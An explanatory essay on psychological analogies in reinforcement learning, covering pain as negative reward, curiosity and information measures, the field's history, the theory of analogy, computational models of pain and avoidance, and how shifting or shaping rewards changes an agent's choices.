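# Pain as Negative Reward, Curiosity as Entropy Minimisation: Psychological Analogies in AI Design and Their Limits

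## Reward, prediction error, entropy and what an analogy claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a single number, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total in future. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from psychology. Engineers speak of reward and punishment, and some have built agents with terms for fear, hunger, mood or curiosity. Two especially familiar borrowings treat pain as negative reward and curiosity as entropy minimisation. In the first, a burn or a collision becomes a number below zero. In the second, a curious agent acts to reduce its uncertainty.

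Pain appeals to designers because people can learn from it without instructions. A child who touches a hot pan learns from the pain without being shown where the hand should have gone. A designer would like to train a robot the same way, by marking the bad outcome and leaving the algorithm to search for better behaviour. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers this a key strength of the method. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) explains that an error in ordinary machine learning measures the gap between an output and the correct output, whereas a reward only evaluates what the agent did.

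Curiosity appeals for a different reason, which is that a useful reward may be too rare to find. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes a humanoid robot whose engineer wants it to push a ball that lies out of its reach. The hand can move a joystick, the joystick steers a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball. If the robot earns reward only when the ball moves, nearly every random movement earns zero and there is nothing to learn from. The experimenters instead let the robot set its own goals and spend its time on those where it was improving fastest. It practised with its hand, then the joystick, then the crane, and was moving the ball within a few hours. (The robot followed its own learning progress and no entropy entered the formula, an early sign that "curiosity" covers several different quantities.)

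People borrow ideas from psychology for reasons besides faster learning. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of 52 papers, lists two others. A robot that displays something like fear shows its user what state it is in, and a psychologist can use a learning agent to test a theory of emotion. A design can do well on one of these three aims and badly on the others.

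### The reinforcement learning machinery

In the standard description, a *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. A negative reward is a *penalty*. A *discount* γ, above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps late counts as 7.29.

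The agent's goal is a high total over time, so it needs an estimate of what each action leads to in the long run. This is the action's *value*:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\right]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *π* the policy the agent follows afterwards, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards that come in turn. The agent starts with poor estimates and corrects them as it goes. In Q-learning, one of the best-known algorithms, each step produces a *reward prediction error* δ, also called the temporal-difference error, and the stored value moves a fraction α of the way towards removing it:

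$$\delta = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$

The first line adds the reward received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state *s′*, then subtracts the value the agent had stored.

Suppose a kitchen robot reaches across a hot plate to get a cup. Its stored value for reaching across is 2. This time it touches the plate and receives a penalty of −10, and the best action in the state where it ends up has a value of 3. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1,

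$$\delta=-10+0.9\times 3-2=-9.3$$

and the new value is 2 − 0.93 = 1.07. The penalty has roughly halved the value of reaching across, and the value is still positive. If going round the plate has a stored value of 0.5, a robot that always takes the higher-valued action will reach across again. A second identical burn brings the value down to about 0.23, and only then does the robot go round. With α = 1 a single burn would have taken the value to −7.3. How many burns the lesson takes depends here on a setting that the designer picked.

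The prediction error and the reward can have different signs. If a robot has stored a value of 5 and finishes its task with a reward of 1, the reward is positive but the error is −4. Neuroscientists later compared the firing of dopamine cells with this error rather than with the reward itself.

The error also depends partly on another of the agent's own predictions, which forms part of the target, so it doesn't compare a prediction only with the facts. Barto traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which adjusted its score for the current board to be closer to its score for later positions. This helps with what Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem. In checkers, the result comes at the end, and the program has to divide credit and blame among the moves that led to it.

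Rewards also differ in where they come from. *Extrinsic reward* is reward for the task the designer wants done, such as moving the ball. *Intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own states or predictions, such as a bonus for entering a state it has rarely visited. Moerland and colleagues point out that an agent can never receive a reward for food in a world without food, but it can receive a curiosity bonus anywhere. They also note that an animal's reward signal is the activity of its own neurons, so in that sense all animal reward is internal, although textbooks usually draw the source of reward outside the agent.

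### Entropy, surprisal and information gain

The second analogy needs some vocabulary from information theory, and a coin is enough to show it. *Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution. Measured in bits, it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because most of the time one can guess the result.

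The *surprisal* of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it. If the model gives tails a probability of 0.1 and tails comes up, the surprisal is −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. Heads, with a probability of 0.9, would have had a surprisal of 0.15 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal expected from a correct model, so weighting these two values by their probabilities gives 0.47 bits again.

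*Information gain* concerns beliefs about the coin, where the other two quantities concerned its tosses. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is either fair or two-headed and thinks the two equally likely. Its beliefs have an entropy of 1 bit. The gain from a toss is the distance between the new beliefs and the old:

$$\text{gain}=\sum_i p_i^{\text{new}}\log_2\frac{p_i^{\text{new}}}{p_i^{\text{old}}}$$

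Tails would settle the question, a gain of 1 bit. Heads would raise the probability of the two-headed coin to two thirds, a gain of only 0.08 bits. Heads has a probability of 0.75, so the expected gain is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.31 bits. That is also the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs.

The entropy of the agent's beliefs falls on average, but it can rise after a particular toss. If the agent had started out 90% sure that the coin was fair, a head would have made it less sure and raised the entropy from 0.47 to 0.68 bits, even though the agent would still have learned something.

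These quantities differ most sharply for a coin that the agent already knows to be fair. Every toss has an entropy of 1 bit beforehand and a surprisal of 1 bit afterwards, but the information gain is always zero. An agent with a bonus for surprisal would therefore keep tossing the coin, while one with a bonus for information gain would stop. "Curiosity as entropy minimisation" does not specify a design until someone says which distribution the entropy belongs to, and the candidates include the agent's beliefs, its predictions and the states it visits.

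### How psychology entered the machinery

The link between pain and learning rules predates the computer. In 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published his law of effect. According to the law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, while those closely followed by discomfort become less so. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. Barto calls this the basic principle of reinforcement learning, though he notes that psychologists dispute the law and have had to modify it, partly because reward and punishment do not have equal and opposite effects. In Thorndike's account, animals also do not learn to expect anything, and outcomes strengthen or weaken habits directly, whereas Q-learning learns only by comparing outcomes with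 expected values.

In *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing (1948) took the human brain as his guiding analogy, compared an infant's cortex to an "unorganised machine", and discussed how to educate such machines by rewards and punishments. In the rule, which Barto reproduces, a machine that reaches a configuration for which it has no set action picks one at random and records the choice tentatively. A pleasure stimulus makes all tentative entries permanent, and a pain stimulus cancels them. Pain in this scheme therefore has no magnitude, and the machine keeps no record of it, so it can pick the same bad action at its next attempt. In Thorndike's account, by contrast, discomfort gradually weakens a connection, and in Q-learning a penalty lowers a stored value. All three mechanisms could be described as "learning from pain", but they would produce different behaviour.

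*Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (Klopf, 1972), a report for a US Air Force laboratory, is the direct ancestor of the modern field. It began from a likeness between nervous systems and societies. Both are networks of many similar elements, both adapt, and both can recover after losing many members. Harry Klopf admitted that this analogy was "a tenuous one" but still reasoned from it that if a brain is like a society, a neuron is like a person. He agreed with Aristotle that people aim at happiness, so he inferred that a neuron is a hedonist too, and that its pleasure and pain must be states a physiologist can measure. He proposed depolarisation, the electrical change that excites a neuron, for pleasure, and hyperpolarisation, which inhibits it, for pain.

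Klopf derived a learning rule from this. If further excitation arrives in the second or so after a neuron fires, the excitatory synapses that made it fire grow stronger. If inhibition arrives instead, the inhibitory synapses that were active when it fired grow stronger, and the neuron becomes less likely to fire in the same circumstances. Over time the neuron should maximise its excitation minus its inhibition. Klopf thus placed pleasure and pain on a single scale from positive to negative, although his rule changes different synapses in the two cases.

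In the late 1970s Barto took a post at the University of Massachusetts on a project to find out whether Klopf's hypothesis was new and worth pursuing. Richard Sutton, a graduate student, joined him. Barto recalled that they were surprised by how little anyone in artificial intelligence had studied this kind of learning, though many thought they had. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, who built an influential early neural network, explained it by comparing it to a boss who improves a worker by trial and error, yet their algorithm corrected its output against known right answers. Because "trial and error" could describe both procedures, the difference between them was easy to miss. Barto and Sutton went on to develop the methods that now define the subject, and their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), is dedicated to Klopf's memory.

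### What an analogy asserts

Klopf's chain of comparisons was loose but still led to something useful. Judging such cases requires a clearer idea of what an analogy claims. The most influential account in psychology is Dedre Gentner's theory of structure-mapping. In her article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she describes an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. The *source* is usually the familiar domain, and the other is the *target*. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) uses the stock example of plumbing as the source and an electric circuit as the target. Pressure drives flow through a pipe much as voltage drives current through a wire, and under ideal conditions the two equations have the same form, even though water is nothing like electricity.

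Pain as negative reward does not require a number in a computer to resemble a burn, so the lack of resemblance is no objection to it. Someone who draws the analogy claims that certain relations carry over: a bad outcome follows an action, and the action becomes less likely in that situation. Finding that they do is no evidence that the number and the burn are alike. People also tend to carry over more than they have checked. Once the relations match, they readily infer that other things true of the source are true of the target, which Gentner calls *candidate inferences*. These may be false, and each needs checking against what is known of the target.

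In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing an analogy's source and target in two columns and comparing them line by line. Some features match (the *positive analogy*), some don't (the *negative analogy*), and some are still unsettled (the *neutral analogy*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* traces these labels to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. A rough table for pain looks like this:

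| Pain in an animal (source) | Penalty in an agent (target) | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Usually follows injury or the threat of it | Follows an event that the designer marked as bad | Positive |
| Makes the behaviour before it rarer | Lowers the value of the action before it | Positive |
| Comes in degrees | Has a magnitude | Positive |
| Arises in the animal's own nervous system | Usually comes from a function that the designer wrote | Negative |
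| Feels bad | No agreed way to tell | Neutral |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy firmly rejects judging an analogy by whether most of the rows match, and says that nobody has ever produced an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy. It uses an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments share all their formal properties, and swans of one colour gather in groups, but no one would conclude that congruent lines do. The matching features have to bear on the one being inferred. Hesse required a causal connection between them in the source, and no known difference in anything essential. The causal requirement is probably too strict, since it would rule out analogies in mathematics, but it is useful for assessing the table above. Moving the last row into the positive column would require a reason to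 think that the teaching effect of pain and its unpleasantness depend on each other.

### Suggesting, explaining and justifying

Designers use psychological analogies to suggest a mechanism, to explain one, or to justify a conclusion about one. Each of these uses needs stronger support than the one before it.

An analogy offered only as a suggestion needs almost no support. Klopf could start by comparing neurons to citizens because the resulting learning rule could be tested on its own, by checking whether a program built on it learns. The main risk is that the analogy will misdirect research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists who thought atoms resonated like tuning forks and so searched spectral lines for the patterns of a harmonic oscillator. The comparison focused their search on those patterns, and away from others, until quantum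 mechanics supplied an entirely different explanation. Worse, a misleading analogy can become entrenched, and researchers may then gather only the data that fit it.

An analogy used as an explanation must meet a stricter standard, because the relations that produce the behaviour in the source must also produce it in the target. "The robot avoids the hot plate because touching it hurt" is a fair summary of the kitchen example if it means that a penalty lowered a stored value. It is a bad explanation if a listener takes it to imply that the robot will guard its arm, or will avoid all hot things after one burn, since neither follows from the update rule. Klopf also wanted his analogy to explain real neurons, so he cited experiments on electrically polarised brain tissue and on conditioning.

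Justification means drawing a further conclusion about the target from the likeness itself. An engineer may argue that an agent needs something like pain because animals do badly without it. A moral argument can work the same way. The website Reducing Suffering moves from the role of pleasure and pain in teaching animals to the question of what we should think of artificial reinforcement learning. Such arguments can be worth making even when they are weak. Darwin claimed that the likeness to breeding domestic animals gave natural selection only a "very slight degree" of probability, and then looked for facts that natural selection could explain.

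Within a few pages of calling his first comparison tenuous, Klopf concluded that a neuron undergoing depolarisation *is* elementary pleasure, and offered this as the solution to the mind-body problem. The learning rule does not depend on that claim, and the rule's success in machines is not evidence for it.

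## How pain teaches, and what else it does

Klopf looked for pain in the electrical state of a single neuron, which left no room for the distinction researchers now draw between nociception and pain. *Nociception* is the sensing of damage by nerve endings that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals that harm tissue or are about to. *Pain* is the experience that may follow. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind associated with actual or potential tissue damage. *A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences on Pain* notes that pain can outlast the damage. After a nerve injury, it can also arise without any other damage.

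Detecting harm does not seem to be enough to keep a body safe. People with pain asymbolia register pain but lack the urge to act on it. *Pain, decisions, and actions* reports that these patients commonly have severe injuries, partly because they do not protect the damaged part afterwards.

In *Pain*, Seymour (2019) proposed a reinforcement learning model that distinguishes nociception from pain. Nociception is the input from which the brain constructs pain, an internal signal that trains its predictions and choices. Similarly, the sweetness of a fruit is a sensory property, but the brain computes how rewarding it is.

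The model offers an explanation for why the same heat can hurt more or less depending on what a person expects, attends to or can control. The right size for a teaching signal depends on how much there is to learn, so these differences need not be errors, as they would be if pain measured damage. Seymour predicts that a brief pain should be stronger when its cause is uncertain, when the person is likely to meet it again and when they can do something about it. He calls the existing evidence mixed, partly because control over a pain usually reduces the uncertainty too. Without this prediction, almost any variation in pain could pass as "tuning". The kitchen robot has no such adjustment and receives the same −10 for every burn.

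### Carrying blame back to an early mistake

Seymour gives the example of five actions in a row that lead to pain, where the learner must work out which one was the mistake. This is the credit assignment problem again, with pain in place of a lost game of checkers. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, an older learning rule from psychology, compares an outcome with what the animal expected just before it. It works poorly when the outcome comes long after the mistake. Q-learning can update before the outcome arrives because its target includes the next prediction.

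Suppose a rat enters a maze, turns left at a junction and passes through three one-way doors. Behind the last door it gets a shock worth −1. A right turn would have been safe. All stored values start at 0, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount γ is 1. If the rat keeps turning left, Q-learning gives these values:

| After shock | Enter maze | Turn left | First door | Second door | Third door |
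|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.69 | −0.94 |

On the first run, only the third door produces an error. On the second run, the second door leads the rat to a place where it now expects −0.5. This produces an error of −0.5 before anything painful has happened, and the value of the second door falls to −0.25. With each further run, the prediction moves one action earlier.

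After the fourth shock, turning left is worth −0.06 and turning right is still worth 0, so a rat that takes the higher-valued action goes right. The penalty spreads back no further than the junction, where the rat could have avoided the shock. Entering the maze keeps its value of 0 because the update uses the value of the best action available at the junction, which is turning right.

Someone who understood the layout could have learned this from one shock. Seymour's model therefore pairs the step-by-step learner with a planning system that works from an internal map of causes. He suggests that fast inborn defences deal with an unexpected pain first, planning then works out what caused it, and the step-by-step system, which needs less computation, takes over once avoidance is reliable. He cites a 2004 experiment he published with colleagues as evidence that people do pass pain predictions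 back to the earliest reliable cue.

### How an absence can reinforce

A rat that turns right avoids the shock but gets nothing else. Early learning theorists were puzzled that the absence of a shock could reinforce anything, since most moments of an animal's life contain no shock. *Safety out of control* describes the usual experiment, in which a tone signals a shock that the animal can prevent by pressing a lever or moving to another place before the shock is due. Animals learn to do this and can keep doing it for a long time. Gross (2006), in *Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward*, gives the example of a monkey that presses a button to avoid a bitter drink and may keep pressing even though it never tastes the drink again.

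Prediction errors supply an answer. Suppose the tone has come to predict a shock worth −1. The rat moves to the other side of the box, where no shock comes and none is expected:

$$\delta = 0 + 0 - (-1) = +1$$

The error is +1 although the reward is zero. In an *actor–critic* agent, one component (the critic) learns how good each situation is, and another (the actor) learns what to do there. The positive error strengthens the move that produced it. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* applies this design to rats and relates it to the much older two-factor theory of the psychologist O. H. Mowrer. In that theory, an animal first learns to fear the warning, then becomes more likely to do whatever reduces the fear. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that these ideas still guide research on avoidance.

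But the same error also updates the critic's value for the tone. With α = 0.5, the first successful escape raises that value from −1 to −0.5 and the second raises it to −0.25, so the relief errors shrink from +1 to +0.5 and then +0.25. If relief alone kept avoidance going, avoidance should fade as the animal came to feel safe. Q-learning suggests why it might not. The agent updates only the values of actions it takes, so as long as the rat always moves, "stay put" keeps its value of −1, and the rat would keep moving even if the shocks had been turned off.

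Brain research broadly supports the link between relief and reward. Oleson and Cheer (2013), in *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance*, report that cues associated with an aversive event inhibit brief releases of dopamine. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* describes the opposite change when an animal avoids an expected harm, and proposes that the pleasantness of relief can stand in for the prediction error. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, tested whether avoiding a loss engages the brain's reward circuitry by scanning 16 volunteers who chose actions to win money or to avoid losing it.

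*The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing* reports on brain activity in 82 people during avoidance learning. The nucleus accumbens and orbitofrontal cortex, both familiar from studies of reward, were more active during successful avoidance than when people learned that a cue was safe. Midbrain regions that process threat were more active early in learning than late. A shrinking prediction error would produce that pattern, but so would a fading sense of danger. Activity in a reward region also does not prove that the region serves the same function each time it is active.

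### What a single penalty leaves out

A penalty changes an agent's later behaviour, but pain also triggers immediate responses. Withdrawal, freezing and a racing heart begin within a few hundred milliseconds, and circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem control them. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes a relay in the brainstem that can produce escape without higher brain areas. Animals do not have to learn these responses, which vary with the species, the threat and the situation. But learning can make them start earlier. If a cue regularly precedes a shock to the eyelid, the animal comes to blink before the shock.

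These defences override other activity, and pain also seizes attention and interrupts planning. This is useful only while nothing matters more than the injury. An animal with a hurt leg and a predator behind it needs to keep running, and its nervous system can reduce the pain. *Midbrain somatostatin-expressing cells control pain-suppression during defensive states* describes how fear reduces sensitivity to pain, an effect that disappears when researchers inactivate part of the amygdala with drugs. *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* cites evidence that hunger, too, weakens pain responses in people and alters responses to inflammatory pain in rodents.

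An ordinary agent can accept pain for a larger goal. If crossing a hot plate gives a reward of −10 and leads immediately to a reward of 15, the total is positive and the agent crosses. In animals, the reaction to pain changes along with the choice. Seymour cites early experiments by M. Eroféeva in which food regularly followed a painful stimulus. After training, the stimulus produced no defensive response, only the responses that anticipate food. Seymour's explanation is that defensive reflexes branch off so early in the pain pathway that the brain cannot easily cancel a reflex without also reducing the pain, so it has to weaken the incoming signal at the spinal cord.

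People and discounting agents also differ in when they prefer pain to come. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of −1 ten steps away counts as only −0.35, so the agent prefers to delay it. People often choose to get a dental procedure over with. Seymour attributes this to dread, the unpleasantness of waiting for pain, which works against discounting. The original penalty does not account for waiting, but a designer could add a small penalty for each step of it.

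A single value for each action can also hide the risk of pain. If an action brings relief worth +1 half the time and pain worth −1 the other half, its average value is 0, the same as that of an action that does nothing. Seymour points to evidence that people learn relief values and pain values in parallel, which gives them something like a best case and a worst case for each action. Some algorithms with separate punishment values copy this arrangement.

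The largest omission is pain that lasts. In *Post-injury pain and behaviour*, Seymour, Crook and Chen (2023) contrast the quick pain of touching a hot saucepan with what follows a real burn. The skin around the burn becomes so sensitive that even a light touch can hurt. A background ache, known as *tonic pain*, continues at rest and usually comes with fatigue, low mood and anxiety. They argue that this state protects the injury by making rest more attractive and ordinary rewards less so. As evidence, they note that painkillers restore normal behaviour in injured laboratory rodents. They concede that few experiments have tested whether the change in behaviour after injury helps animals survive. Because resting makes it harder for an animal to find food and protect itself, they expect long recuperation mainly in animals that can go without food or whose group will feed and guard them.

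### Learning about relief while in pain

Tonic pain discourages activity and makes it harder to concentrate, which can make it harder to find a way to end the pain. Zhang, Mano and colleagues (2018), in *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, studied how people learn to get relief under these conditions. Nineteen volunteers wore a heat pad of about 44 °C on the left arm. On each trial they saw one of two images and pressed a left or right button, and a successful press cooled the pad by 13 °C for four seconds. For one image the two buttons brought relief 80% and 20% of the time, and for the other 60% and 40%. In matched sessions the same people saw the same sequence of images and outcomes but had no control over them. Relief here means the end of ongoing pain, whereas for the rat in the shock box it meant the absence of an expected pain.

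A prediction-error model with a fixed learning rate best explained the volunteers' choices, and activity in the dorsal putamen, a region deep in the brain, tracked the model's errors. The volunteers' pain ratings depended instead on *associability*, a running average of the size of recent errors. When associability was high, meaning that relief had recently been hard to predict, they rated the ongoing heat as less painful.

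The effect was small, with an average correlation of −0.18 that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Control by itself made no difference to average ratings, which were 6.97 when people chose and 6.91 when they did not. The link between associability and pain was not significant in the passive sessions, but neither was the difference between the two kinds of session, so the experiment does not show that the effect depends on having a choice.

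The researchers ran a second experiment with 23 new volunteers, who chose among three images whose chances of relief drifted over time. The volunteers rated their pain before each outcome, so that disappointment could not affect the ratings. High associability again went with less pain (p = 0.015), and it predicted the ratings better than the size of the last error did. This replication makes the finding considerably more credible. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the nervous system easing tonic pain when there is something to learn about relief, though they acknowledge that associability can be high for random cues as well as learnable ones. An image that brought relief at random half the time would keep producing large errors, and so would keep the pain down even after there was nothing left to learn.

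### Injury as a hidden state

To protect an injury for the right length of time, the brain has to know whether it has healed, and it has no direct access to that fact. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, build a model around this uncertainty. A person needs to do something demanding, such as fetch groceries, and does not know whether an injury has healed. In the case of a leg, they hold a belief *b*, the probability that it is still injured, and choose among four actions with these rewards:

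| Action | Leg still injured | Leg healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Go out | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Test the leg | −4 | 0 |
| Wait | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Going out or resting ends the episode. Testing and waiting each give a noisy reading of the leg's condition, and the person can then choose again. The expected reward is 100 − 500*b* for going out and 200*b* − 100 for resting. The two are equal when *b* is 2/7, or about 0.29. Someone who thinks the leg has a 60% chance of being healthy should still rest if they must decide immediately, because the penalty for walking on an injured leg is much larger than the penalty for resting a healthy one.

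They usually do better by finding out. At *b* = 0.5, the best immediate choice is to rest, with an expected reward of 0. Someone who knew the truth would get +100 either way, and testing reduces the reward by only 2 on average. In the model, this is why people prod and flex an injury even though it hurts.

Testing is also far more informative than waiting. In the simulation, the average test readings for injured and healthy legs are 15 units apart, with a spread of 15. The average readings from waiting are only 5 units apart, with a spread of 30. If the belief *b* starts at 0.5, a typical reading from a healthy leg lowers it to about 0.38 after a test, but only to 0.497 after a wait.

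The model then defines tonic pain as proportional to *b*. It also makes the pain of a test depend on *b*, so testing a healed leg still hurts if the person believes it may be injured.

### How protection becomes chronic pain

Chronic pain can develop in this model without further damage. Mahajan and colleagues simulated a leg that had healed and raised the penalty for testing an injured one from 4 to 16. The agent then preferred to wait, which gave it very little information, so it kept believing in the injury for most of the episode and rested more often than before. Similarly, the rat that always left the shock box could not discover that the danger had gone. Chronic pain can also develop when the agent starts with too strong a belief in the injury, which then takes many readings to correct.

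Seymour and colleagues describe further ways the estimate can go wrong. After an injury, sensitisation amplifies the signals the brain uses as evidence of injury, and the brain may not correct enough for its own amplification. After an amputation or nerve damage, the brain no longer receives some of the usual evidence. Seymour and colleagues do not claim that these errors explain all chronic pain, because some patients have a continuing source of damage. Their account fits the finding in *Pain, decisions, and actions* that excessive avoidance makes chronic pain worse and strongly predicts disability.

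The model is still a sketch, in which the simulated leg neither heals nor deteriorates during an episode. Mahajan and colleagues chose the rewards rather arbitrarily and have not yet fitted the model to patient data. They also assume that tonic pain corresponds to belief in an injury. They say that if actions that yield information turned out to reduce tonic pain, the pain would better match the value the person expects from their situation. Zhang and colleagues' ratings give some reason to take that alternative seriously. Seymour worked on the experiment, the simulation and both reviews behind this account, so a test by another group would be particularly useful.

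### Which functions an engineer could copy

An agent can learn to respond to harm from an ordinary penalty and a standard learning rule, without a separate component called pain. It can attribute a penalty to an early action, register a positive error when an expected harm does not arrive, continue avoiding harm, and accept a penalty in return for a larger gain.

Fast defence needs more than negative reward, but it is easy to copy. A robot can cut power to its arm when a sensor detects a collision, under a fixed rule that overrides whatever else the robot is doing. The rule needs no learning and has to be in place before the first collision. There is less reason to copy the way animals suppress pain for a more important goal. If Seymour's anatomical explanation is right, animals dull the signal because their reflexes branch off early in the pain pathway. An engineer can disable a reflex in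 software without altering the sensor reading, which also preserves the record of damage.

The most promising function to copy is the lasting protection of a damaged part. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, simulated 2,000 floor layers whose knees wore out at different rates, which they could not know in advance. Each worker received a signal that grew with the load on the knee and its existing wear. Workers who ignored the signal lasted until an average age of 55.2. Those who remembered how much each task had hurt and moved to gentler work lasted until 59.6 and produced more over their careers. Workers who received the same signal but forgot it overnight lasted only about one year longer than those who ignored it. The signal stops when the harmful work stops, so without a memory of it the work soon seems harmless again.

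Maass used the signal to limit how much painful work the workers could choose, rather than subtracting it from their reward. Q-learning would also have stored a memory of the harm in its values, but it might have needed many painful trials, each of which wears the knee. His result comes from a simulation in which he set the variation between knees himself. The benefit also depends on the setting. A simulated care robot served 323 months with the signal and 51 without it, but in that case the memory shortened its service by 34 months. A rover gained little from the signal beyond what simple caution already gave it.

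Two other designs address how a machine could recognise damage and decide how much it matters. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* describes a system that learns the normal course of its movements and treats large prediction errors as signs of a fault, so nobody has to model each injury by hand. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) describes a simulated body that learns how strongly to respond to an injury, and the response rises with the energy needed for repair. Hunger suppresses the part of the response that comes from damage receptors, but the injury still registers as a deeper drain on the body's reserves. A designer could use that arrangement to make a penalty reflect how much harm the damage does, without accepting the paper's claim that the quantity is a feeling.

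A robot that infers its own injuries could also make the mistake behind chronic pain and keep protecting a joint after a technician has replaced it. Engineers have remedies that patients lack, such as resetting its injury estimate after a repair or having it move the joint under a very light load every morning, even if it expects the movement to go badly.

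## What a negative number does in a learning algorithm

When the kitchen robot burned its arm, the penalty of −10 lowered the value of reaching across because the outcome was worse than the robot had estimated. A penalty of −0.5 would have given an error of −0.5 + 2.7 − 2 = +0.2, making the robot slightly more inclined to reach across. The update rule compares each outcome with an expectation, so the sign of the reward alone doesn't determine whether the value goes up or down.

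### Moving the zero point

Suppose a robot works forever with a discount factor of 0.9. At each step it can polish a tray for a reward of 1 or idle for a reward of 0. Always polishing has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and always idling has a value of 0. If we subtract 2 from every reward, polishing brings −1 per step and has a value of −10, while idling brings −2 per step and has a value of −20. Every reward is now negative, but the robot still polishes because polishing still has the higher value.

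In general, adding a constant *k* to every reward in an endless task adds the same amount to every value:

$$k+\gamma k+\gamma^2 k+\dots=\frac{k}{1-\gamma}$$

With *k* = −1 and γ = 0.9, every value falls by 10. Since all the actions in a state lose the same amount, their order stays the same and so does the best policy. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, state this result and add that multiplying every reward by the same positive number is equally harmless. Rewards in such a task are like temperatures in Celsius, where differences mean something but the position of zero is a convention. (This is awkward for anyone who hopes to count an agent's penalties as its pains.)

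### When the task can end

The result depends on the task going on for ever. Suppose instead that an agent can walk ten steps to a goal worth +5 or one step into a pit worth −2, that either one ends the episode, and that there is no discount. The agent goes to the goal. Its designer would like it to hurry, and so charges 1 for every step:

| Route | Steps | Total without the cost | Total with a cost of 1 per step |
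|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 | +5 | −5 |
| Pit | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The agent now chooses the pit because the designer subtracted the same number from every step, and the route to the goal has ten steps while the route to the pit has one. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the agent would still choose the goal, since that route totals 0 and the pit route totals −2.5. The preference flips only when the penalty exceeds 7/9, or about 0.78. Discounting doesn't change the agent's choice at the original penalty. With γ = 0.9, the goal route totals about −4.58 and the pit route −3.

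Adding a positive constant causes the opposite problem. With a bonus of 1 per step, an agent that walks straight to the goal gets a total reward of 15, but one that wanders for 90 steps first gets 105, so an agent can keep increasing its total by never finishing.

Even so, step penalties are common and often work. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward design (Klassen, 2016), describes a grid world with a penalty of 1 per step and no exit except the goal. The penalty does what the designer wants there, because the shortest route has the smallest total penalty. The pit causes trouble because it is a second, quicker way out.

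Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that Sun and colleagues missed a problem with the constant shift. An agent that ends the episode avoids all the later penalties. To preserve the original preferences, the designer has to make the penalty on the last step *k*/(1 − γ) instead of *k*. With a discount of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 per step, the last penalty must be 10. Either route then loses exactly 10 in discounted terms, and the agent again prefers the goal, at −8.06, to the pit, at −12. The same care applies when a programmer cuts off each training episode after a fixed number of steps, since that also ends the episode.

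### Rewards that cancel out

The correction is a special case of a theorem about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Shaping can easily go wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

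In Klassen's small example of the problem, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives +2 and a step back −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it does this for long enough, it collects more reward than the goal gives. The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 whenever the agent steps back. The total for going forward and back is then −2, as it was before the designer added anything.

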